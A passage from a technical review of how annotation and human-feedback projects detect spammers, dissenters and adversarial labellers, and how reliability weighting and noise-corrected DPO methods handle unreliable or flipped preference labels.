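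The most direct way to detect outlying labellers is to include items whose answers the project already knows. Raykar and Yu, in *Ranking annotators for crowdsourced labeling tasks*, describe this as a common way to filter out spammers. *Crowdsourcing subjective annotations using pairwise comparisons reduces bias and error* (2023) gives the example of a project on family resemblance that included questions about whether a cartoon character was related to a human.

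Suppose a project uses 20 test items with two possible answers and removes any labeller who gets fewer than 14 right. Someone who flips a coin passes 6% of the time, and someone who is right 80% of the time fails 9% of the time. The correct answers must also be balanced between the two options, because if 16 of the 20 are "harmless", a spammer who always answers "harmless" passes.

Test items work best when their answers are beyond dispute, because an item with a disputable answer measures agreement with whoever wrote the answer key. Test items therefore show whether a labeller is paying attention, but not how well the labeller judges difficult cases.

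### Agreement with the other labellers

Outlying labellers can be detected without an answer key by measuring how well they agree with other labellers. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues, 2025) tests a simple method that calculates Cohen's kappa between a labeller and each of the others, averages the results, and removes the people with the lowest averages. It also tests CrowdTruth, which multiplies a labeller's agreement with other individuals by their agreement with the combined label, and penalises disagreement less on items that divide the whole group.

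For preference comparisons, *Crowdsourcing subjective annotations using pairwise comparisons reduces bias and error* suggests estimating a score for every item from all labellers' choices, then checking whether each labeller's choices correlate with the score differences. An attentive labeller should usually choose the higher-scoring item. A correlation near zero suggests spam, but the labeller could also have different standards.

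### Comparing distributions of labels

Another rule ignores individual items and compares how often a labeller uses each label with how often the group does. One measure of the difference is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which *Anomaly Detection and Correction in Large Labeled Bipartite Graphs* (2018) defines as

JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σₖ P(k) log₂(P(k)/M(k)) + ½ Σₖ Q(k) log₂(Q(k)/M(k))

P is the labeller's distribution, Q is the group's, and M is the average of the two. The result is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no labels in common.

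Suppose the group marks 20% of comments harmful and one labeller marks none. The average of the two distributions is 10% harmful and 90% harmless. The first sum is log₂(1/0.9) = 0.152, and the second is 0.2 × log₂(0.2/0.1) + 0.8 × log₂(0.8/0.9) = 0.064. Adding half of each gives a divergence of 0.108. A project would flag the labeller if this exceeded its chosen threshold.

The threshold should depend on how many items each person labelled. If each comment has a 20% chance of being harmful, a careful labeller who sees ten comments will find none harmful 11% of the time. With 100 comments, this would almost never happen. The rule also works only if labellers receive similar mixtures of items.

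*Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (2025) applies similar reasoning to exclude one labeller of Chinese–English translations, who marked an exceptionally high number of errors and whose scores had a differently shaped distribution from the others'. All the other labellers' error counts were within two standard deviations of the mean. The excluded labeller was unusual, but may have marked more errors because they were more attentive.

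*How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) treats detection as a statistical test that can fail by penalising a diligent labeller or by missing a careless one. It is harder to avoid both mistakes when diligent and careless labellers give similar answers. Suppose careless labellers match a reference answer 50% of the time. If diligent ones match it 60% of the time instead of 80%, detecting the careless ones takes about eleven times as many items. The paper also notes that careless answers are easier to detect when they follow a fixed pattern than when they are unpredictable.

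### Spammer scores

Raykar and Yu define a spammer as somebody whose answers do not depend on the true label. For two classes, their score is

S = (sensitivity + specificity − 1)²

A perfect labeller scores 1. Someone who marks 30% of harmful comments and 30% of harmless ones as harmful has a sensitivity of 0.3 and a specificity of 0.7, so their score is 0.

With K classes, the score compares every pair of rows in the labeller's confusion matrix:

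S = (1 / K(K − 1)) Σ (θ(c, k) − θ(d, k))²

The sum covers every pair of true labels c and d and every reported label k. In one of the paper's examples, a labeller reports the three labels with probabilities 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25 whatever the true label is. The rows of this labeller's matrix are identical, so the score is 0. In Bayes' theorem, an answer from this labeller multiplies the probability of every true label by the same number, so it provides no information.

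This differs from low accuracy. If 80% of comments are harmless, someone who always answers "harmless" is 80% accurate but scores 0. Someone who reverses every label is 0% accurate but scores 1, because flipping their labels back recovers every correct answer. In a workshop talk, Ipeirotis (2011) also recommends correcting a labeller's systematic errors before measuring the remaining uncertainty.

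Raykar and Yu simulated ten good labellers, ten spammers and ten who usually gave the wrong label. They ranked the labellers by the lower end of each score's 95% confidence interval instead of the score itself, because many people label only a few items. All ten spammers ranked at the bottom.

### A spammer and a dissenter with the same agreement score

Suppose the group's combined labels mark 20 of 100 comments harmful and 80 harmless. The table treats these labels as the truth, as a Dawid–Skene model effectively does when the group is large.

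| Labeller | Agreement | Kappa | Divergence | Spammer score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spammer who always answers "harmless" | 80% | 0 | 0.108 | 0 |
| Spammer who marks a random 20% harmful | 68% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Biased labeller who reverses every label | 0% | −0.47 | 0.278 | 1 |
| Dissenter who marks 20 more comments harmful | 80% | 0.55 | 0.035 | 0.56 |
| Adversary who passes 5 harmful comments | 95% | 0.83 | 0.003 | 0.56 |

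The first spammer and the dissenter have the same raw agreement, although only the dissenter has read the comments. Kappa and the spammer score distinguish them. The distribution rule misses the random spammer, who uses the labels in the usual proportions, and gives the dissenter a higher divergence. The adversary has the best agreement and the same spammer score as the dissenter.

Even kappa and the spammer score can fail to separate a dissenter from a spammer. Suppose most labellers choose between two responses by tone, while one carefully checks the facts, and the two standards favour the same response in half of the comparisons. The fact-checker then agrees with the group 50% of the time and has a kappa and a spammer score of 0, the same results expected from someone flipping a coin.

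Telling these two apart requires other evidence. On test items with obvious answers, the fact-checker should do well and the coin-flipper should be right half the time. Repeating some items also helps, because a coin-flipper will give the same answer only half the time. Someone who always gives the same answer passes the repetition test but fails a balanced set of test items. An adversary who answers well except on a few chosen items can pass both tests.

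A dissenter and a biased labeller can have the same confusion matrix, so the matrix can't distinguish them. In the table, the dissenter labels as harmful all 20 comments that the group considers harmful and a quarter of those it considers harmless. A Dawid–Skene model would treat the extra harmful labels as a tendency to over-report and correct for it. That is right if the labeller misunderstood the scale, but if they considered these comments carefully and judged them harmful, the correction replaces their view with the group's.

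*ARTICLE*, a method by Dutta, Pandita and colleagues (2025), detects labellers who contradict themselves rather than those who disagree with the group. It gives a language model ten of a labeller's answers and uses it to predict the rest. If the predictions are poor, it treats the labeller as inconsistent and removes them. At the setting highlighted in the paper, this kept about 70% of labellers in one dataset of offensive comments and 55% in another. Democrats were generally the most likely to remain.

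Language models then predicted each political group's combined labels better than they did after filtering with CrowdTruth. In the first dataset, for example, the F1 score for Republicans was 0.671, compared with 0.642 for CrowdTruth. But removing people whose answers are hard to predict should make the remaining labels easier to predict, whether or not they are more accurate. The researchers acknowledge that the method cannot reliably separate justified disagreement from real inconsistency, and that it works less well when people have labelled few items. A study discussed later found that dropping inconsistent labellers can also change verdicts about harm.

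### Detecting coordinated adversaries

*Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (Traganitis and Giannakis, 2021) examines the agreement rates between all pairs of labellers. If errors are conditionally independent, two people's confusion matrices and the class frequencies determine how often the two labellers agree. Adversaries who coordinate their wrong answers agree more often than independence would predict.

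The method separates labellers whose agreement rates fit the pattern expected of independent labellers from those whose rates don't. It then needs outside information to decide which group is honest, either one labeller known to be trustworthy or an assumption that most labellers are honest. It also requires more than K² honest labellers for K classes, so at least five for a two-label task.

In one simulation with 60 labellers, the adversaries gave the same wrong answer on half of the items and the right answer on the rest. The Dawid–Skene model's accuracy fell quickly to 50% as the number of adversaries grew, while the new method stayed much more accurate. But when adversaries imitated ordinary labellers and corrupted only a small share of the items, the new method put all the labellers in one group and detected none of the adversaries.

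Like colluders, dissenters who share a view agree with one another more often than independent errors would produce, so the agreement table cannot be used to tell colluders from people who read the instructions differently.

### Flagging single labels

Some projects keep the labeller but drop individual labels. They train a model on the labelled data and flag an item if the model gives its recorded label a low probability. A large model may memorise the labels it was trained on, so it is safer to train on part of the data and check the rest.

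This precaution doesn't remove the circularity, because the model learned which labels are probable from the same labellers. In the earlier example of labellers who favour longer responses, a model that learns their habits exactly gives the correct label a probability of only 30% in comparisons where the longer response is worse. Dropping every label with a probability below 40% raises the share of correct labels from 65% to 73%, but it also deletes every correct label in those comparisons.

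A low probability can also mean that people disagree about an item. Anand, Mokhberian and colleagues (*Don't Blame the Data, Blame the Model*, 2024) found that models trained only on combined labels have low confidence on texts that divide labellers. Earlier studies had treated these texts as mislabelled. Methods that allow several true labels for an item increased the models' confidence on these texts, so at least some of the low confidence seems to come from how the models were trained rather than from labelling mistakes.

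### How human-feedback projects choose labellers

Labels were hard to check in early work on human feedback. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) notes that its comparisons had no unambiguous right answers, especially when two texts were similar, and that low agreement made quality control harder for the company supplying the labels.

Agreement remains a common way to select labellers. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) lists agreement with other labellers and with experts as two standard criteria. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) describes a further step in which researchers choose a group of high-performing labellers as "super raters".

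The 2022 project behind *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* selected its labellers on four criteria:

1. Agreement with the researchers about which texts were sensitive.
2. Agreement with the researchers' rankings of model responses.
3. The quality of responses they wrote to sensitive prompts.
4. Their own account of the topics and cultural groups for which they could recognise sensitive speech.

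The researchers made the final choice of candidates subjectively, with soft cutoffs of 75% for the two kinds of agreement and 6 out of 7 for the written responses. In the 2020 summarization project, researchers agreed with each other about 73% of the time. The tasks differ, but a 75% cutoff may require candidates to agree with researchers about as often as researchers agree with each other.

Nineteen of the selected labellers answered an anonymous survey. About 75% were under 35, and 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. Without the same information about rejected candidates, we can't tell whether the selection process changed the demographic mix.

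For the HelpSteer2 dataset, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) filtered much more heavily after labelling began, excluding about half of all the labels they collected. They kept the three most similar of up to five labels per response, as HelpSteer3-Preference later did. Their supplier removed labels from people it considered untrustworthy or who consistently disagreed with others. The researchers then dropped about 10% of the samples because the remaining helpfulness scores were too far apart.

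HelpSteer2's weighted kappa for helpfulness rose from 0.465 initially to 0.706 after the supplier's changes and 0.791 after the final filter. Clearer guidelines probably account for some of the first increase, but, as with HelpSteer3-Preference, filtering by agreement raises kappa by itself. With only two options, at least three of any five labels must match, so keeping the three that agree most would produce perfect agreement even if the labels were coin flips. Filtering also raises kappa on HelpSteer2's five-point scale, but by less.

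A better test is whether training on the filtered data produces a better reward model. The same language model scored 88.8% on the RewardBench test after training on HelpSteer2 and 66.1% after training on the original HelpSteer dataset. However, HelpSteer2 also had newer responses, more labels per response and a better labelling procedure, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of filtering.

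Wang and colleagues acknowledge that labellers can differ because of subjectivity, individual preference or misunderstanding. For HelpSteer3-Preference, they likewise explain that a large disagreement may mean the task is too subjective or that labellers missed something important. Their filter removes the comparison in either case.

### What filtering removes

Filtering can save money and protect simple methods from spam. In *Eliminating Spammers and Ranking Annotators for Crowdsourced Labeling Tasks*, Raykar and Yu (2012) repeatedly removed likely spammers and re-estimated the labels using only the remaining labellers. They report that this was at least as accurate as earlier methods and used significantly fewer labellers.

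However, removal isn't always necessary. *Inferring ground truth from multi-annotator ordinal data* (2013) added up to nine random ratings per item to a set of search-engine results. Averages and majority votes degraded most, while models that estimate each labeller's expertise were more resistant. Spammers who rate at random are also the easiest kind for such models to handle.

Real spammers may behave differently. Fleisig and colleagues looked at 22 datasets and found only two suitable ones that still included answers from known spammers. In DICES-350, 123 people judged the safety of 350 items, and the dataset's quality checks had identified 19 of them as spammers. The other dataset was a survey in which 207 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers, 40 of whom were identified as spammers, answered 16 questions.

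Most spammers in both datasets were hard to distinguish from other labellers. Those who stood out tended to give nearly the same answer every time, so their answers were less random than those of genuine labellers. Rules based on agreement can miss these spammers, because someone who always gives the most popular answer agrees with the group fairly often.

On DICES-350, the kappa filter and MACE identified spammers most accurately when they removed only the lowest-scoring 2% to 4% of labellers. That is at most about five people, so at least 14 of the 19 spammers remained. On the survey, no filter was more accurate at any cutoff than assuming that everyone was genuine. Removing a genuine person lowers accuracy by as much as removing a spammer raises it, so at least half of the people removed at every cutoff were genuine.

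Stronger filtering generally reduced the variety of answers, with CrowdTruth reducing it most. Once the filters removed more than about 5% of labellers, the average answers moved further from those of the genuine labellers. The survey is an extreme case because it asked workers about their own opinions and experiences, so disagreement doesn't indicate error. Both sets of spammer labels also come from quality checks that could be wrong.

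Suppose 30 of 100 labellers consider a type of comment harmful. If a project removes the 20 labellers who agree least with the majority, and all 20 come from this group, the share of remaining labellers who consider the comments harmful falls from 30% to 12.5%. Anyone who sees only the filtered data would underestimate how controversial the comments are.

Keeping every labeller but combining their answers with a Dawid–Skene model can have a similar effect. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) compared the model's probabilities for DICES-350 with the distribution of all the labels. With ten labels per item, the model's probabilities were many times further from that distribution than simple counts of the same ten labels. The comparison favours simple counts because the reference is also a count of labels, but it is fair if the goal is to learn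 how opinion is divided.

Fleisig and colleagues recommend adding evidence that does not depend on agreement, such as the time people spend on the task and their answers to unambiguous test questions. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *A Taxonomy of Rater Disagreements*, suggest that more context, time or expertise should reduce disagreement caused by mistakes, but not disagreement caused by differing beliefs. To tell the two apart, a project could give a sample of disputed items back to the same labellers with more information and time before deciding whom to remove.

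## Does weighting labellers by reliability improve training on human feedback?

A project can give less weight to the preferences of labellers who seem unreliable instead of removing them. Two recent methods do this when training language models, and both usually raise scores on automated tests. It is less clear that the gains come from identifying which labellers are reliable.

### A reliability parameter for each labeller

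In the standard Bradley–Terry model, everyone has the same chance of choosing the worse response in a given comparison. A common extension multiplies the score difference by a number βⱼ for labeller j:

P(labeller j prefers A to B) = σ(βⱼ(r(A) − r(B)))

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). Suppose A's score is 1 higher than B's. A labeller with a β of 1 chooses A 73% of the time, as in the standard model. With a β of 2 the figure is 88%, and with a β of 0 the labeller is flipping a coin. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) treats β as a labeller's ability, while *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) treats it as their commitment to the task. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, also allow negative values. A labeller with a β of −1 chooses A only 27% of the time, so a model can learn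 from this person by reversing their choices.

An older alternative, Crowd-BT, gives each labeller a probability η of reporting the choice that the standard model would produce. Otherwise, they report the opposite:

P(labeller j prefers A to B) = ηⱼ σ(r(A) − r(B)) + (1 − ηⱼ) σ(r(B) − r(A))

The two versions differ most on easy comparisons. If the score difference is 1, a labeller with a β of 0.5 picks the better response 62% of the time, and one with an η of 0.8 picks it 64% of the time. If the difference is 6, the figures are 95% and 80%. The first version suits labellers who have trouble seeing small differences, and the second suits those who sometimes click the wrong button. In *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026) estimate a separate weight for every comparison. They note that using one weight per labeller would give Crowd-BT.

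### Why scores and reliabilities trade off

In the first version, the probabilities depend only on β multiplied by the score difference, so doubling every score and halving every β leaves them unchanged. GLAD has the same ambiguity of scale between ability and easiness. A developer can fix the scale by setting one labeller's β to 1, which makes the other β values relative to that labeller's.

Hosseini and colleagues fix the largest absolute value of β at 1. They prove that the labellers' choices then determine the scores and reliabilities, except that a constant could be added to every score, which is harmless, or every sign could be reversed. The proof requires that chains of comparisons connect all the items and that labellers have some comparisons in common.

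A reversed sign would train a system to produce the responses that people like least. To avoid this, Hosseini and colleagues start with every score at zero and trust every labeller equally, so the first update follows the majority. In simulations, the method found the right direction in all 200 runs with three reliable labellers and one who tended to choose the worse option, but in none with one reliable labeller and three of the other kind. When it started from large random scores, it succeeded in only 36% of runs, even with a reliable majority. The researchers designed the method for control tasks such as simulated robotics, and have not shown that it works with real labellers or language models.

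### Expertise that varies by subject

A single β per person also assumes that each person is equally reliable on every subject. Suppose half of the comparisons are about programming and half are about medicine, and the better response always scores 1 higher. A programmer has a β of 2 on programming and 0 on medicine, and a nurse has the reverse. Each is right 88% of the time on their own subject and 69% of the time overall, so a model with one β per person gives both a β of about 0.8. When they disagree about a piece of code, the model weights their votes equally and they cancel out, even though the odds are more than 7 to 1 that the programmer is right.

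*The Expertise Problem* raised this difficulty for human feedback in 2022. Liu and colleagues describe newer work that lets reliability vary with the type of prompt or depend on the labeller's background. But more detailed models need more data. In MultiPref, a public preference dataset, the average labeller supplied 184 labels, or about 18 per subject if spread over ten subjects. Even if the right answers were known, an estimated accuracy of 80% on one subject would have a standard error of about nine percentage points. *Moving Beyond Medical Exams* (2025), which collected clinicians' judgements, reduces this kind of problem by estimating each clinician's parameters from that clinician's answers to all the questions.

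### How RGPO works

Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization (RGPO) combines the Dawid–Skene model with DPO. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, describe five steps:

1. Convert each labeller's answer to "first response better", "tie" or "second response better".
2. Use EM to fit a Dawid–Skene model with these three labels, which gives each labeller a three-by-three confusion matrix.
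3. Infer the most probable true label for each comparison, and drop the comparisons where it is a tie.
4. Calculate each labeller's reliability score q, the average of the three diagonal entries in their matrix.
5. Weight each remaining comparison by how strongly its labellers agree, counting reliable labellers more.

The fifth step ignores tie votes. If the labellers who chose the first response hold a share p of the total reliability, the agreement score is one minus the entropy of the vote:

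s = 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

This is 1 for a unanimous vote and 0 for an even split. The final weight is w = ½(1 + tanh(s/λ)), where λ is usually 1.

RGPO then multiplies the DPO loss by this weight. DPO uses the fact that if a language model π maximises its score, minus τ times a penalty for moving away from the original model π_ref, then

r(x, y) = τ log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + τ log Z(x)

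Here x is the prompt, y is a response, and Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Z(x) is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. Putting the difference into the Bradley–Terry formula gives the loss for a comparison in which response a beat response b:

L = −log σ(τ log(π(a | x) / π_ref(a | x)) − τ log(π(b | x) / π_ref(b | x)))

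Minimising L makes a more likely relative to b than it was under the original model. RGPO minimises wL instead.

For example, suppose labellers with reliability scores of 0.7, 0.7 and 0.6 choose the first response, and one with a score of 0.5 chooses the second. Then p is 0.8, s is 0.28 and w is 0.64. If all four were equally reliable, w would be 0.59, so reliability has a fairly small effect on the weight. A unanimous vote has a weight of 0.88 and an even split 0.50, so even the most contested comparison counts for more than half as much as a unanimous one.

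The reliability score also overrates spammers. Someone whose answers don't depend on the responses has three identical rows in their matrix, so their score is 1/3, about half the MultiPref average of 0.646. The log-odds weights described earlier would give this person no influence. Their answers also have no effect on the true label inferred in RGPO's second and third steps, but they still count in the fifth step.

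### Results on MultiPref and HelpSteer2

Huang and colleagues tested RGPO on two datasets, using only the labellers' judgements of helpfulness. MultiPref has 10,461 comparisons by 227 labellers, with four labels per comparison. They also used 11,824 comparisons from HelpSteer2, which does not identify its labellers, so they treated each of the six label positions as a labeller.

They trained two language models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The baseline was ordinary DPO on labels chosen by a vote in which all labellers counted equally, with ties dropped. They tested the models on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, which both use an AI judge to compare a model's responses with those of an older GPT-4 model. AlpacaEval 2 has 805 instructions and also reports a length-controlled score, which adjusts for the judge's preference for longer responses. Arena-Hard has 500 queries, which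 are more difficult. The table shows the percentage of comparisons each trained model won.

| Model and training | AlpacaEval 2 | Length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, before this training | 31.6 | 30.3 | 36.9 |
| Llama, MultiPref, DPO | 39.5 | 35.6 | 43.7 |
| Llama, MultiPref, RGPO | 40.7 | 38.3 | 46.6 |
| Llama, HelpSteer2, DPO | 29.0 | 28.8 | 35.0 |
| Llama, HelpSteer2, RGPO | 29.4 | 31.8 | 36.7 |
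| Qwen, before this training | 43.3 | 49.1 | 74.4 |
| Qwen, MultiPref, DPO | 49.7 | 50.8 | 78.2 |
| Qwen, MultiPref, RGPO | 51.2 | 52.0 | 77.1 |
| Qwen, HelpSteer2, DPO | 40.3 | 44.3 | 74.8 |
| Qwen, HelpSteer2, RGPO | 39.8 | 46.4 | 76.9 |

RGPO improves on DPO in ten of these twelve comparisons, by up to three points. But on HelpSteer2, four of the six RGPO scores are lower than the model's score before preference training.

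The researchers also added RGPO to IPO and SimPO, two variants of DPO. Across all 36 comparisons, RGPO raised the score in 32 and lowered it in four, with a median gain of 1.6 points. Every gain of more than 3.1 points was with SimPO. The largest was 20 points, on HelpSteer2, where SimPO alone cut Llama's Arena-Hard score from 36.9% to 6.1% and adding RGPO raised it to 26.1%. Preventing a failed training run is useful, but it is weak evidence that reliability weights extract more information from good data.

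Huang and colleagues report that 15 of the 32 gains are statistically significant. However, their settings list only one random seed, so the tests probably don't account for how much scores vary between training runs. The results for different values of λ suggest that this variation could be large. As λ rises from 0.5 to 3 in steps of 0.5, Llama's length-controlled scores on MultiPref are 36.1, 38.3, 37.7, 36.9, 36.4 and 39.1. They span three points, slightly more than RGPO's gain over DPO. The best score came from a λ of 3, which makes the weights nearly equal, between 0.50 and 0.66.

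### Better labels or fewer contested comparisons?

RGPO also changes which comparisons the model learns from. On MultiPref, equal voting produces ties in 12% of comparisons, while RGPO's Dawid–Skene model infers ties in 29%. Both methods drop ties, so RGPO trains on 19% fewer comparisons (7,424 instead of 9,177). On HelpSteer2, ties rise from 12% to 32%. The researchers present RGPO's shorter training time as a further benefit, but the time per pass through MultiPref falls by 19%, as expected from the smaller dataset alone.

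Part of the gain may therefore come from discarding contested comparisons. The next table shows the results of training Llama on MultiPref with only some parts of RGPO, and of leaving out labels that labellers had marked as "not confident" or "random guess".

| Method | AlpacaEval 2 | Length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 39.5 | 35.6 | 43.7 |
| DPO without low-confidence labels | 38.7 | 36.1 | 45.2 |
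| Agreement weights only | 39.0 | 35.8 | 42.5 |
| Inferred labels only | 40.1 | 37.5 | 45.4 |
| Full RGPO | 40.7 | 38.3 | 46.6 |

The inferred labels alone account for 50% to 70% of the gain, depending on the test, while the agreement weights alone do not help. The inferred labels remove more ties and may also change which response counts as better, and the experiment does not separate these two effects.

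The confidence filter doesn't separate them either, because it removes only 1,712 of 41,844 labels, or about 4%, but it still produces half of RGPO's gain on Arena-Hard. A fairer control would use a simple rule to drop 19% of the comparisons, such as those with the narrowest vote margins, and then train with ordinary DPO.

The HelpSteer2 results also make it doubtful that knowing who gave each label matters much. The same person may be in the third position on one comparison and the first on another, so a position's confusion matrix can mix several people's habits. Huang and colleagues argue that the positions still carry information, since their reliability scores range from 0.479 to 0.699 and the rating scale is used differently across them. These differences could have another cause. For example, if the dataset's creators requested extra labels only when the first few disagreed, the later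 positions would contain harder items, which would explain their lower reliability even if the labellers were equally reliable.

Higher scores from an AI judge do not show that RGPO inferred the right preferences. The judge may favour responses that labellers would not, and a model can score higher by producing them. A direct test would check both RGPO's inferred labels and ordinary majority labels against trusted labels for the same comparisons.

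### Estimating reliability during training

RE-PO does not need several labels per comparison, because it uses the language model's own prediction as a second opinion. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, give each labeller a reliability η, as in Crowd-BT. If the language model being trained gives the recorded choice a probability p, the probability that the choice is correct is

c = pη / (pη + (1 − p)(1 − η))

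Suppose p is 0.2. If the labeller's η is 0.9, then c is 0.69, and training still favours the recorded choice. If η is 0.6, then c is 0.27, and training favours the opposite choice. During training, the method updates each labeller's η towards the average c over their labels.

On MultiPref, RE-PO raised Llama's length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 score from 36.7% to 41.1% and Mistral-7B-Instruct's from 28.8% to 31.8%. RE-PO keeps every comparison, so these gains can't come from dropping ties.

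The gains may not come from telling labellers apart, either. Cao and colleagues also trained on datasets with no information about labellers, treating all the choices as coming from one person. The corresponding gains over DPO were 3.3 points for Llama and 7.0 for Mistral. The datasets differ, so this comparison is only suggestive. Running RE-PO on MultiPref with a single shared η would show more directly how much it helps to distinguish the 227 labellers.

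The seven-point gain also depends on the settings. It came from starting η at 0.9 and moving it a tenth of the way towards its new estimate at each update. The other settings in the paper gave gains of 1.6 to 4.9 points. In two cases, the score without length control was lower than with ordinary DPO.

Cao and colleagues prove that RE-PO's reliability estimates converge to the true values if the language model's predicted probabilities match the true preferences. In a test with artificial noise, the estimates were close to the true reliabilities. A real language model may share a bias with its labellers, such as a preference for long responses. RE-PO would then overestimate the reliability of labellers with that bias and underestimate the reliability of those without it. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that a badly misaligned starting model could give wrong labels high confidence.

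### Unreliable or just different?

A labeller with unusual tastes can also get a low reliability score. If labellers split evenly between two responses, everyone may be indifferent, or half may strongly prefer each one. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that identifying hidden types of labeller requires rankings of at least three responses, so pairwise choices are not enough. In the examples Huang and colleagues discuss, RGPO gives high weights to factual questions and low weights to creative writing and subjective advice. A model trained this way learns less from the tasks where people's tastes differ most.

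*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) instead proposes weighting labellers by their own consistency, including whether they give the same answer when asked later, in different words, or with the responses reordered. This would avoid penalising careful labellers who disagree with the others, but it would also give full weight to someone who always chose the longer response.

### Why most public datasets are unsuitable

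Testing these methods properly requires a dataset that records which labeller gave each label, and preferably has several labels per comparison. Huang and colleagues found very few public datasets with several labels per comparison, and used only two. One of them, HelpSteer2, lacks labeller identities, as do the datasets in RE-PO's main experiments. Anthropic's HH dataset and PRISM have one labeller per prompt.

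With a fixed budget, collecting four labels per comparison means collecting a quarter as many comparisons. Releasing a code number for each labeller would cost much less, and would be enough for methods like RE-PO that can learn from single labels. But each person must label enough comparisons for their reliability to be estimated. Huang and colleagues found that the lowest reliability scores on MultiPref, those below 0.4, belonged mostly to people who had labelled very few comparisons, so the scores are weak evidence of how careful those people were.

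Developers who don't know which labeller made each comparison can still weight comparisons by other information. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) multiplies the loss by how strongly the labeller preferred one response, so the strongest preferences count three times as much as the weakest. The paper suggests that this probably makes training more robust to labelling errors. That is plausible if strong preferences are less often mistaken, but when one of the strongest preferences is wrong, the error also counts three times as much as an error in one of the weakest.

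## Can training correct for wrong preferences when each comparison has one label?

A comparison with only one label can't be checked against a second, but training can still allow for mistakes if the developer knows how often they happen. The simplest assumption is a constant flip rate ε, meaning that every recorded preference has the same probability ε of being the reverse of the true one, regardless of the labeller or the responses.

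Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, build this assumption into the DPO loss by adapting an older correction for noisy labels in classification. They calculate the loss twice for each comparison, once for the recorded order and once with the two responses swapped, and combine the results:

corrected loss = [(1 − ε) × loss(recorded order) − ε × loss(reversed order)] / (1 − 2ε)

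If ε is 0.2, the recorded order has a weight of 1.33 and the reversed order has a weight of −0.33.

On average, the corrected loss equals the loss that the true label would have given. Let A be the loss for the true order and B the loss for its reverse. The label is right with probability 1 − ε, and the corrected loss is then [(1 − ε)A − εB] / (1 − 2ε). The label is flipped with probability ε, and A and B then change places. Averaging the two cases by their probabilities cancels the B terms and leaves [(1 − ε)² − ε²]A / (1 − 2ε), which equals A because (1 − ε)² − ε² = 1 − 2ε.

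For example, if the model gives the true order a probability of 90%, A is 0.105 and B is 2.303. With ε at 0.2, the corrected loss is −0.627 for a correct label and 3.035 for a flipped one. With four correct labels for every flipped one, the average corrected loss is 0.105, equal to A.

### The cost of the correction

In this example, the losses for the two possible labels are 3.66 apart after the correction, compared with 2.20 before it. The correction always widens this gap by a factor of 1/(1 − 2ε), so the variance that flips add to the loss is

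ε(1 − ε)(A − B)² / (1 − 2ε)²

This is 0.44 times (A − B)² when ε is 0.2, 6 times when ε is 0.4 and about 25 times when ε is 0.45. When ε is one half, right and flipped labels are equally common, so the labels contain no information and the formula divides by zero.

Chowdhury and colleagues prove, for a simplified class of models and under some conditions on the data, that training with flipped labels takes about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many comparisons as training with clean ones, where ε is the flip rate. That is 2.8 times as many at a flip rate of 20% and 25 times as many at 40%.

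The correction also works only on average. For any single comparison, the corrected loss falls without limit as the model becomes more certain of the recorded order, because the correction subtracts the loss for the opposite order, which keeps growing. A model that could memorise every comparison separately would therefore become certain of the flipped labels too. The method works only if the model treats similar comparisons alike, so that the right labels outweigh the flipped ones.

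Label smoothing, an earlier remedy, adds ε times the reversed loss, whereas the corrected loss subtracts it, and has no denominator. This moves the learned probabilities towards 50% instead of away from it. If people truly prefer a response 90% of the time and 20% of labels are flipped, 74% of the recorded labels favour that response. With enough data, a model learns a probability of 74% from ordinary DPO, 64% from label smoothing and 90% from the corrected loss. Smoothing may stop a model from overfitting, but it doesn't undo the flips.

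### What one label leaves open

These calculations assume that ε is known, but it usually can't be determined from the labels. Suppose 70% of the labels in a large group of similar comparisons favour the first response. If no labels are flipped, the score gap under the Bradley–Terry model is log(0.7/0.3) = 0.85. If 20% are flipped, the true preference rate is (0.7 − 0.2)/0.6 = 83%, and the gap is 1.61. Both explanations fit the labels equally well and imply that the first response is better, but the second requires DPO to change the log ratio of the model's probabilities for the two responses by nearly twice as much.

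A third response to the same prompt could help estimate how often labels are flipped. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the score gap between A and C is the sum of the gaps between A and B and between B and C. If A beats B in 70% of labels and B beats C in 70%, then A should beat C in 84% of labels if there are no flips, but in only 78% if the flip rate is 20%. This test works only if the Bradley–Terry model is right and prompts have more than two responses.

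Each method therefore needs a further assumption to choose between the explanations:

- Robust DPO, the method of Chowdhury and colleagues, assumes a known, constant flip rate. In practice, they propose tuning it by cross-validation.
- Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, assume that the flip rate depends in a simple way on a few measurable features of the comparison.
- Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, assume that similar texts deserve similar scores.
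- El Mansouri, Seddik and Lahlou (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, measure error rates on problems with known answers, and assume that the same rates apply during training.

### Flip rates that vary between comparisons

Xu and colleagues' method, Flipping-Aware DPO, treats labelling as two stages. A person first forms a preference as the Bradley–Terry model describes. Something external, such as a distraction or deliberate tampering, may then reverse the label. If the language model gives the recorded order a probability p, the loss is

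−log[(1 − ε(x))p + ε(x)(1 − p)]

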